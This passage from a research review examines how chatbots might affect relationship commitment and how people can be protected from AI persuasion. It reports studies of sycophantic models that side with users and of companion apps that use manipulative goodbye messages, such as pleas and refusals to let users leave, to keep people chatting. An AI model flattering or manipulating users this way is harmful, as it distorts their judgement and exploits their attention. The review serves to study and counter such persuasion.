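| Anna, bad year | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Ben, good month | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, bad month | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

Anna gets no more out of her marriage this year than Ben gets out of his relationship, but he leaves and she stays. Her total would be 0 without the flat, the friends and the twelve years, and she would be on the point of leaving too.

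*Commitment and its theorized determinants* (Le and Agnew, 2003), a meta-analysis of 52 studies with 11,582 participants, found that commitment correlated at 0.68 with satisfaction, −0.48 with alternatives and 0.46 with investments. Together these three factors explained nearly two thirds of the variation in commitment, and commitment predicted which relationships would end. The equal weights in the example are therefore too simple, since satisfaction matters most. Causation may also run partly from commitment to the other factors, because someone who has decided to stay has a reason to see the relationship as good and the alternatives as poor.

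Following people over time helps a little with that problem. *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model* (Rusbult, 1983) tracked dating relationships and found that commitment grew as satisfaction and investments rose and alternatives got worse. Satisfaction rose when the relationship became more rewarding, but changes in its drawbacks had no significant effect on satisfaction. If that holds for marriages, a chatbot that lists Tom's faults should do less damage than one that makes his company seem less enjoyable.

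According to *The Investment Model* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011), the model also describes commitment to jobs, sports and public policies, as well as people who stay in abusive relationships. Because staying can be harmful, a chatbot that weakens someone's commitment to a partner may be helping them.

### How committed people defend the bond

Committed people seem to protect their relationship by thinking less of the alternatives. *Resisting Temptation* (Johnson and Rusbult, 1989) reports three studies. In one, participants rated possible partners from what looked like a computer dating service. The more committed they were to their own relationship, the lower they rated the alternatives, especially when judging extremely attractive people as partners for themselves. Another study followed people over time. Those who stayed in their relationships came to see their alternatives as worse,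 while those who left came to see them as better.

The size of the threat matters too. *The commitment calibration hypothesis* (1999) reports an experiment in which some participants judged an attractive person and others judged the same person after learning that he or she was attracted to them. The paper links devaluing the attractive person to a match between the threat and the participant's level of commitment. Anna may therefore see no need to devalue a friendly chatbot, because it hardly looks like a rival.

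Committed people also tend to notice alternatives less. In eight studies, DeWall, Lambert and colleagues (2011) found that people who generally avoid closeness paid more attention to attractive alternatives and showed more interest in meeting them. The researchers attributed this to lower commitment. Committed people also excuse a partner's faults. Anna may blame Tom's temper on his job search and let a harsh remark pass. In Rusbult and colleagues' account, commitment keeps a relationship going through habits like these.

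Most of this evidence compares people who already differed in how committed they were, so it can't fully separate cause from effect. People who rarely notice other potential partners may find it easier to commit.

These defences differ from those people use for an opinion. If a chatbot refutes Anna's view of the congestion charge, she can change it on her own. If it criticises her husband, Tom, he can apologise, explain himself or cook dinner. She also sees him every day, which gives her new evidence that the chatbot did not choose. Their shared bills and habits continue whatever she thinks of him that evening. But unlike an opinion, the marriage also depends on Tom, who might leave even if no argument has ever weakened her commitment.

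### Where AI should succeed and fail

Under the model, one argument against a partner should fail where commitment is high. If a conversation lowers Anna's satisfaction by a point in the bad year, her total falls from 9 to 8. The same conversation could make Ben leave if his total was already close to zero.

Gradual influence is more likely to work. A chatbot could lower Anna's satisfaction a little each week, perhaps by making Tom seem unsympathetic by comparison. It would have only her account of each quarrel, so if it tended to agree with its user, it would keep taking her side. It could also become an alternative to Tom by offering comfort or even romance. Investments are harder to change because the twelve years have already happened, though a chatbot could argue that Anna shouldn't waste another year.

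Anna might stay even after all this. If her satisfaction fell from 3 to 1 and her alternatives rose from 3 to 8, her total would be 2, and she would stay.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with its users or flatter them whether or not they deserve it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) measured how common it was in 11 models available by mid-2025. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the most popular answer was that they were. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

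The team then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the situation, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves.

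| Experiment | How right people felt, flattering minus critical AI | Willingness to repair, flattering minus critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Own conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences are in points on a seven-point scale. The effect on willingness to repair was three times as large for imaginary disputes as for real ones, as one would expect if a real bond and real knowledge of the other person limit a chatbot's influence. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including whether people read a single reply or had a conversation.

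The comparison may also overstate the effect of flattery. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version and no group without AI, so the result can't show how much the flattery reduced people's willingness to apologise and how much the criticism increased it. The flattering version did endorse users' actions about as often as the commercial models of the time, so the experiment gives a reasonable idea of what people would gain if those models were much tougher on them.

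The later paper *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the flattering model did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They may still have felt more in the right, which is what Cheng and colleagues measured, but the null result is a reason to suspect that the critical model produced a good part of the earlier gap.

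Neither experiment measured whether anyone apologised. Cheng and colleagues also chose fairly low-stakes conflicts, such as leaving someone out or interfering in another person's business, and not all of them involved a partner. Someone can refuse to apologise to a partner without wanting to leave them. But making up after conflict helps keep satisfaction from falling, so many unmade apologies could matter over a long marriage. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering model's answers referred to the other person and their point of view less often than the critical model's did. People still rated the flattering model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

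### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the effects of repeatedly seeking advice by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, including situations where the AI's agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help somebody.

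By the end, people who had talked with the flattering version of the AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had talked with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, 0.20 SD). They spent about as much time with others as before. They did not feel less understood by other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI. The gap in how understood people felt by humans and by the AI was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the flattering group.

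This resembles the slow route that the investment model suggests. Satisfaction depends on what a person expects, and an AI that always responds with understanding could raise those expectations without changing anything Tom does. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the AI's style, so people unhappy with their social lives for other reasons may also have rated the people around them as less understanding.

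The drop is small. It would take Anna's satisfaction from 3 to about 2.7 on the scale in her example, and the question covered social life in general. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the flattering model made them expect that being understood by someone they would normally confide in would take more effort. The effect was stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. Nobody knows whether the effects keep growing after three weeks or level off as people get used to being flattered.

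Discussing a relationship with a chatbot does not necessarily weaken it, even though the chatbot hears only one side. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that acts as a relationship therapist. The study recruited 258 people, about half of them married, who had a partner and a particular problem to work on. Half talked with Amanda for 20 to 30 minutes. The others wrote about a recent disagreement from the viewpoint of a neutral person who wants the best for everyone. Relationship satisfaction rose in both groups, and the gains lasted for at least two weeks.

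The trial had no untreated group, so people who joined at a low point might have felt better anyway. It still provides some evidence against the idea that sympathy for one partner automatically turns that person against the other, since Amanda was instructed to offer validation and empathy, though it was also told to ask questions and eventually suggest ways to improve the problem. The participants presumably wanted to stay together, and the researchers had excluded people who reported domestic violence or frequent emotional abuse, so the results provide little evidence about someone who is looking for permission to leave.

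### A model that remembers

Personalisation added little to persuasion in the levers study, but it might matter more for a relationship, where being known is part of the appeal. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included the foundations of a good relationship and how people show affection. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

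People felt closer to the AI by about 0.15 points with each session, whether or not it was personalised. After the first session, they were less ready to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the model that remembered nothing. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know someone too early may feel intrusive. People disclosed personal information increasingly often to the version with a memory, but did not describe their conversations with it as more intimate.

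After five days, participants in all three groups were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking humans had fallen in the group without personalisation and the group whose chatbot had a memory, but not in the group whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile. This may be because a chatbot working from a profile feels more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend.

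That explanation is a guess. The study had no group without AI, so the falls could also come from answering the same questions twice. The difference between the groups is better evidence, and it was clear for experts (about 0.3 points) but only marginal for friends. Nobody asked participants how committed they were to their partners, and five days is a short time to disturb a long relationship. The study shows how quickly an AI can become a comfortable adviser, but not whether Anna would then take fewer of her worries to Tom.

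### AI companions as an alternative

A companion app gives a chatbot a name, a personality and a lasting role, often as a friend or lover. In a survey of people who use companion chatbots, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that 11.8 per cent described the relationship in romantic terms. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Replika users reported feeling closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. The researchers thought these users might be more reclusive than most people.

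The investment model fits people's bonds with AI companions fairly well. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes interviews with people who spent hours shaping a character and then lost it when the company changed its software or rules. Some started again, while one gave up on virtual relationships after her last AI boyfriend "broke down". In the interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people drifted away from AI partners when their exams were over, when they had recovered from a break-up with a human, or when they missed physical closeness. In the model's terms, their satisfaction had fallen or a better alternative had appeared.

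An AI partner is at a disadvantage against a spouse because it gives people few ways to invest in the relationship. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) point out in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that people cannot eat, raise children or do chores with a chatbot. A chatbot also has no tangible needs, so people miss the benefits of making sacrifices for a partner. Anna has a mortgage with Tom, and nothing comparable could tie her to an app. Ben has little to lose, so an AI companion would be a more serious competitor for his attention.

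People can also have a human partner and an AI partner at the same time. One married woman interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) first asked a chatbot for workout advice, then talked to it about her unhappy marriage, and eventually held a wedding ceremony with it. She took off the ring when her husband was home. She was unhappy in her marriage before the romance began, so the AI may not have lowered her commitment to her husband. It might even have helped her stay by giving her some of what the marriage did not. Another participant left her AI partner when she began a relationship with a human.

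*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found avoidance of human relationships in 4.3 per cent of posts and stories of damage to relationships with family and friends in 2.1 per cent. These are percentages of posts rather than people, and members have little reason to post about such damage.

Randomised trials give better evidence of how AI companions affect the rest of a person's social life. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to use Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one study in which a companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube or a journal did, and about as much as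 a human stranger. In another, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen human peer, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. No trial has compared a companion with a spouse.

Taking AI away can also reduce loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, whose members also met others in person more often (0.18 SD). Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered.

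These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. An evening with an AI companion may be better than an evening with YouTube, even though people turn to one another more when they go without AI for a fortnight. Most people in the deactivation experiment used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks. In 7.7 per cent of written answers, they mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. In a marriage, this displacement might matter more than any argument from an AI. If Anna stops asking Tom how to fix the boiler or word an awkward email, she loses small occasions for contact even if her opinion of him stays the same. However, the effects were small, and the researchers did not report them separately for partners.

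### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Some companion apps also try to strengthen users' commitment to the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps answered with a manipulative message 37 per cent of the time on average, from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

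The team then tested such messages on 1,161 American adults. After chatting with a companion for 15 minutes, participants said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| A refusal to let the person go | 63 | 1.6 |
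| A complaint that it had not had an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| A protest that the person was leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for them | 42 | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The hint kept them mostly by making them curious, while the other replies drew extra messages partly by making people angry. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

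The apps gained a minute or so of attention, which is very different from commitment. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using an app, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. The plea "I exist solely for you" may have worked so poorly because the participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has spent a year with one might find it much harder to ignore.

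### Break-ups after chatbot advice

Stories about chatbots and couples are easy to find. One man in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) turned to an AI companion called Rick after discovering that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and Rick suggested that leaving might help him heal. A reporter for Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) tried ChatGPT as a counsellor with her boyfriend, and described a friend who uses it to rule out dating prospects. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), one man said he had a girlfriend because of AI, while others thought it had improved their conversations but not the relationship.

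Press reports of couples who separated after one of them consulted a chatbot are anecdotes, and they cannot show that the chatbot caused the separation. People usually ask whether to leave because they are already thinking about it. If a million people asked a chatbot about a troubled relationship in one year, and 5 per cent of them would have separated anyway, 50,000 break-ups would come after a chatbot's advice even if the advice had no effect. Reporters could easily find examples among them, while people who asked and then stayed are less likely to make the news.

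The most closely related trials measured outcomes other than commitment to a partner. Manchanda, Moharir and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, asked people how satisfied they were with the advice and how they felt about the AI. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a single chatbot session for people whose relationship had already ended, and its main outcome was distress a week later.

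Since researchers could hardly use a chatbot to attack people's marriages, they could add Rusbult's questionnaire to trials that compare flattering with neutral AI advice, or ordinary AI use with a few weeks without it. They would learn whether commitment falls and, if so, whether satisfaction or people's view of their alternatives changed first. The effects should be largest among people who had invested little in their relationship when the trial began.

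A trial that counted actual separations would have to be far larger. If 3 per cent of couples would part within a year without the chatbot and 4 per cent with it, researchers would need about 5,300 couples in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to question both partners, because Anna's answers might not change while Tom, who has noticed that she now shares her worries with the chatbot, becomes less sure that he wants to stay.

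## Inoculation and warnings

Anna has twelve years of evidence to set against anything a chatbot writes about Tom, but almost none for her belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal, although she may never have doubted it. In the early 1960s, William McGuire called beliefs like this cultural truisms, meaning beliefs so widely shared that people hardly ever hear anyone attack them. He argued that they are among the easiest beliefs to destroy because nobody practises defending them.

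McGuire compared resistance to persuasion with resistance to disease. Someone raised in germ-free surroundings looks healthy but may fall badly ill at the first infection. A vaccine uses a weakened virus to help the body build defences. Inoculation against persuasion likewise exposes people to a weak attack on their belief, and refutes that attack, before they meet a strong one.

### The toothbrush experiment

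McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the idea in 1961 on college students, using truisms about health such as the value of brushing after every meal and of yearly chest X-rays. In the first session, students worked on short defences of the truisms. A supportive defence gave reasons for the belief, while a refutational defence dealt with objections to it. Two days later, the students read a strong attack. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, gives the average ratings on a 15-point scale:

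| Treatment | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| No attack | 12.62 |
| Attack alone | 6.64 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.39 |
| Refutational defence, then attack | About 10 |

A single attacking essay lowered students' ratings of a belief from near "definitely true" to the border between "uncertain" and "probably false". The refutational defence prevented more than half of this drop. The supportive defence prevented almost none of it, although it made the belief look stronger among students who read no attack, whose average rating was 14.34. A belief can therefore be rated highly and still be easy to overturn.

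*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes an inoculation as having two parts. The first is threat, the realisation that a belief is open to attack, which gives people a motive to defend it. The second is advance refutation, which answers weak objections and so gives people arguments to defend it with. One of McGuire's texts, for example, defended the truism that everyone should see a doctor once a year by raising the objection that annual visits would swamp medical services, and then answering it. A supportive text provides arguments but not the motive, because readers see little reason to study arguments for something obvious.

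People may know more arguments against truisms than McGuire assumed. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, asked students to write arguments against truisms. They wrote an average of 2.8 in five minutes, about as many as they wrote against more disputed statements. Yet when McGuire and Papageorgis had asked students to defend truisms without an outline, about half produced one argument or none. People may know some objections to a truism and still have no answer to them. If so, they are vulnerable because they lack practice in defending the belief, even if they know the case against it.

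How much people care about the truism also seems to matter. In *Effect of Using Truisms of Different Involvement Levels*, Isaacs and Atkins (1972) found that McGuire's predictions held for a truism with low personal involvement but not for one with high involvement.

### How well the effect has held up

Fransen and colleagues repeated the 1961 experiment with 679 Dutch students and two truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. After an attack two to seven days later, belief fell by 2.22 points among students who had read no defence, 2.40 among those who had read a supportive essay and 1.40 among those who had read an inoculation. Inoculation reduced the loss of belief by a little over a third compared with no defence, but this benefit was clear only for education, not for antibiotics.

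The design may somewhat overstate the inoculation's benefit. Students gave their first rating after reading the defence, and the inoculation may have lowered that rating slightly by mentioning objections. If we compare only the ratings after the attack, inoculated students were 0.6 points above undefended ones, instead of 0.8. The researchers also dropped students who rated either truism below 10 after the first session, which would have removed anyone whose rating the inoculation had pushed below that level.

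In their pilot test, none of the original truisms still qualified as a truism. Average belief in them ranged from 6.25 to 11.73, below the researchers' minimum of 13. A model's training data may therefore contain plenty of arguments against beliefs that hardly anyone disputed in 1961.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) found that inoculated people resisted persuasion more than others, by about 0.4 SD compared with no treatment and 0.2 SD compared with a supportive message. It includes none of McGuire's own experiments, because he reported too few statistics. Banas and Rains did not find that people resisted more when they felt more threatened, although the theory predicts this. Most of the resistance might come from the refutations, or people may be poor at reporting how threatened they feel.

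### Games, videos and general suspicion

Much recent work tries to protect people from whole classes of misinformation. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn the tricks of fake news by using them to gather followers. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas. Viewers became better at recognising the techniques, including in a field experiment on YouTube. Fransen and colleagues object that such training leaves out a crucial part of McGuire's treatment, which is strengthening a particular belief. Someone could recognise that a post uses scapegoating and still believe it.

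The protection from inoculation also fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 participants over time. Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade sooner. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the training made the protection last longer.

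A more serious objection is that training may make people more suspicious of true news as well as false. Suppose Anna reads ten false headlines and ten true ones. Before training, she calls seven of the false ones and three of the true ones fake. After training, she calls eight of the false ones and four of the true ones fake. She catches more misinformation but is no better at telling true from false. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments on inoculation games and concluded that the games mostly had this effect.

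Simchon and colleagues (2025) replied with *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which pooled 33 experiments. They found that inoculation helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the training, but their conclusion is better supported because it draws on more data. It also matters whether a defence against chatbots improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious, since a chatbot may be correcting a person's mistake.

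### Unexamined beliefs in a conversation with AI

Inoculation theory predicts that widely shared but unexamined beliefs are easy to undermine. In a study by Fransen and colleagues, students were nearly certain that investing in education matters, but one opposing essay lowered their ratings by about three points out of 15 if they had been given no defence. A chatbot can write such an essay against any truism and then answer the reader's objections.

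In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,414 Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, including the ideas that a government's budget works like a household's and that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. They found that 93 per cent held at least one. Participants then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to talk them out of one of these beliefs while staying truthful. Among people who received no warning about the model, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34 per cent abandoned the belief or switched to the economists' view.

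That is a large change for a short chat, but regression to the mean probably contributed, because everyone began with at least moderate agreement and every group talked with the persuasive model. The beliefs are also not pure truisms, since American politicians often argue about immigration and tax cuts. A cleaner test would pair a belief that people have never heard disputed with one they have often defended, match the two for confidence and importance, and have a chatbot attack both.

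### Arguments nobody prepared for

Practice in refuting arguments should protect people if a chatbot uses those same arguments. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) also tested new arguments. In a single two-hour session, 168 students read their defences and an attack, which used either the arguments that the defence had refuted or new ones. Students who were given neither a defence nor an attack gave an average rating of 12.44.

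| Defence before the attack | Belief after refuted arguments | Belief after new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Refutation alone | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive arguments alone | Not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refutation and supportive arguments | 11.51 | 11.25 |

(The undefended students appear in both columns because they had seen no arguments refuted.) Refutation gave almost complete protection against the arguments it covered and none against new ones. Adding supportive arguments, which had done little alone, prevented about half the damage from new arguments. McGuire proposed that the refutation shocked students into taking the supportive material seriously.

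A delay between the defence and the attack may also help. In another of McGuire's experiments that Vinson reviews, the attack came a week after the defence. It cut belief from 13.23 to 5.73 among undefended students, but only to 8.70 among students who had read refutations of arguments other than those in the attack. McGuire thought that people who had learned their belief was vulnerable spent the week finding their own reasons for it.

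These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to prepare people for a particular chatbot. The AI in the contest with human persuaders made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and a short inoculation could answer only a few of them. McGuire's attacks were also fixed essays, which couldn't respond to a reader's objections. If Anna has learned one reply to a claim about tooth enamel, a chatbot can answer that reply within seconds. A good inoculation against AI would therefore probably give people reasons to hold their belief as well as refutations of the arguments against it, and leave them a few days to think before the conversation.

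People may not need to be prepared before an attack on their beliefs. In McGuire's single-session experiment, refuting the arguments after the attack brought belief back to 12.31, about the same level as refuting them beforehand. This fits the finding that corrections worked after chatbots had promoted conspiracy theories. But someone can only correct an attack if they know it took place.

### Warning people about the chatbot's motive

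A general warning is easier to deliver because its writer doesn't need to know what the chatbot will argue. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before the chat, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can make unintentional mistakes and may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

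In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of five answers, one of which decided which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, a borderline result that could be due to chance. The longer warning, which also named the chatbot's side, reduced it by 3.5 points. Naming the side added almost nothing, perhaps because people can work it out within a message or two.

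Orchinik and Rand pool both studies and conclude that warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60. The true figure could well be lower. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. The 48 per cent is an average of 32 separate percentages, most of them from groups of roughly 27 people, and the more precise ones count for more. If a small unwarned group moves a lot by chance, the warning's percentage effect looks both larger and more precise, which tends to push the average up.

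A quarter may also be too low. The chatbot always argued against people who clearly leaned to one side, so part of the 8.4 points was probably regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent. The 8.4 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 16.3. A cut of between a quarter and a half seems a fair estimate. Trust in generative AI did not clearly fall, so people seem to have applied the warning only to the conversation they were having.

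DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a warning that gave people a partisan reason to distrust ChatGPT. Some participants read that it had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. Others read a stronger version that also described the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with Donald Trump for Democrats or Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. Another group read only that models can be biased, with no direction specified, and that AI companies try to correct this.

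| Warning before the chat | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Skewed towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Same, with Altman's ties and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion compared with the message about undirected bias, so hearing that a model favours the other side protects people more than hearing that it is biased in some unspecified way. Orchinik and Rand found that naming the side made no difference, but their general warning already described the chatbot as having a motive to mislead, whereas the message about undirected bias described a flaw that companies were working to fix.

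The model's claims were accurate, so the stronger warning made people less likely to accept a correction. Only 22 per cent of those who saw it gave up the misconception, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no warning. It also slightly reduced people's trust in chatbots and their willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A politician who calls a chatbot partisan could therefore make supporters less likely to believe its corrections as well as its propaganda.

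One way to model such a warning in the Bayesian formula is to raise the message's variance, since the warning makes the message seem less reliable. In the earlier example, Ben moved 30 points when the message had an SD of 20. If a warning raises that SD to 35, he moves only 15. Carla's shift falls from 3.5 points to 1.2, a larger proportional cut, because her prior is firmer. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not find that the effect depended on how much people said they knew about the topic, but self-reported knowledge is a rough measure of certainty. The formula also treats true and false claims alike, so a warning modeled this way does not protect against false ones in particular.

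### Learning how a model works

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the responses that people prefer, while a running score shows how well they are learning. Some of the examples show how a model picks up stereotypes or learns emotional appeals. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

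The 274 participants then met one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. The first asked for donations to Save the Children, the second asked for money without naming a cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while favouring "featured" ones. People who had played the game had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded. If half the comparison group were persuaded, about 37 per cent of the players would have been. The estimate is very rough, with a plausible range from 1 to 66 per cent lower odds.

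Players were less likely to give way in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity. Among those who did pay, players gave more than the comparison group to Save the Children ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that players could tell good requests from bad ones. The evidence is weak because few people in each group paid, and the game may have affected who paid as well as how much they gave. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the game and the video, so reduced trust can't easily explain why players resisted better.

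### Labels and writing assistants

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to do much less to reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The label made no clear difference, although nearly everyone who saw it believed it.

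In their warning, Orchinik and Rand told people why a model might mislead them, but a label gives people no particular reason to be suspicious. Ben may even think a machine knows more about traffic than a campaigner does.

But warnings about bias also failed in two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues on AI writing assistants. The 2,582 participants wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested sentence completions favouring one side. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side, and moved further than when people read similar material as ordinary text. Most participants did not notice the bias. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on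 a five-point scale, and reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. According to Scientific American, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, concluded that neither a warning before the task nor an explanation afterwards reduced the effect.

A warning may fail here because the assistant doesn't present an argument that people could reject. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can doubt its figures, but a suggested half-sentence mainly affects which thoughts come to mind as a person writes. The finished text is also the person's own, and Foster's pilot study suggests that writing an argument could itself change the writer's opinion. Students who wrote arguments against their own opinions tended to move towards those arguments, and more of them had moved a week later. The study had no comparison group, so some of that movement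 may have been noise. Still, people who write an essay that leans one way could partly persuade themselves, whatever they think of the software.

Warnings seem to work better when people can check the AI's output for themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people judged from images of tissue samples whether a patient had a disease, using recommendations from an AI that made systematic errors. They then judged more samples without the AI, which tested whether they had absorbed its bias. A warning about errors reduced the bias they absorbed. Each image contained the evidence needed to catch a bad recommendation, whereas a person writing an essay about a social issue has no such evidence on the screen.

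### Do people bother to argue with a machine?

McGuire's defence depends on people using the replies they have practised. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes research suggesting that they may not use them on a chatbot. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite view. A language model wrote all the partner's messages, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was another person. Participants argued back less and were more persuaded when they thought they were talking to an AI.

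The reason seems to be that people see little point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many thought that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in its code. Tomaino does not say how large the effects were, and the topic was when to exercise, which few people care deeply about. Boissin and colleagues found no such difference for conspiracy beliefs, but they compared an AI with a supposed human expert, whereas Tomaino's participants compared an AI with someone like themselves. People may also see little point in trying to change an expert's mind.

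If the effect is general, an inoculation could give Anna good replies that she never uses. She might still think of an objection without typing it, and that could even protect her better, because the chatbot can't answer an objection it never receives. But someone who sees no point in replying may not bother to think of a reply either.

A warning about motive could restore people's willingness to argue. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who received the stronger partisan warning wrote more and argued more, rather than simply dismissing the model or ceasing to pay attention. This doesn't prove that arguing protected them, since people who already distrusted the model may have argued more for that reason. But it fits McGuire's idea that people need both motive and material to defend a belief.

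None of these AI experiments gave people a full inoculation, in which they learn that one of their beliefs is open to attack, read refutations of some objections to it, and then face a chatbot that attacks it. Orchinik and Rand wrote in September 2026 that little work had developed or tested ways to protect people from persuasion by conversational AI.

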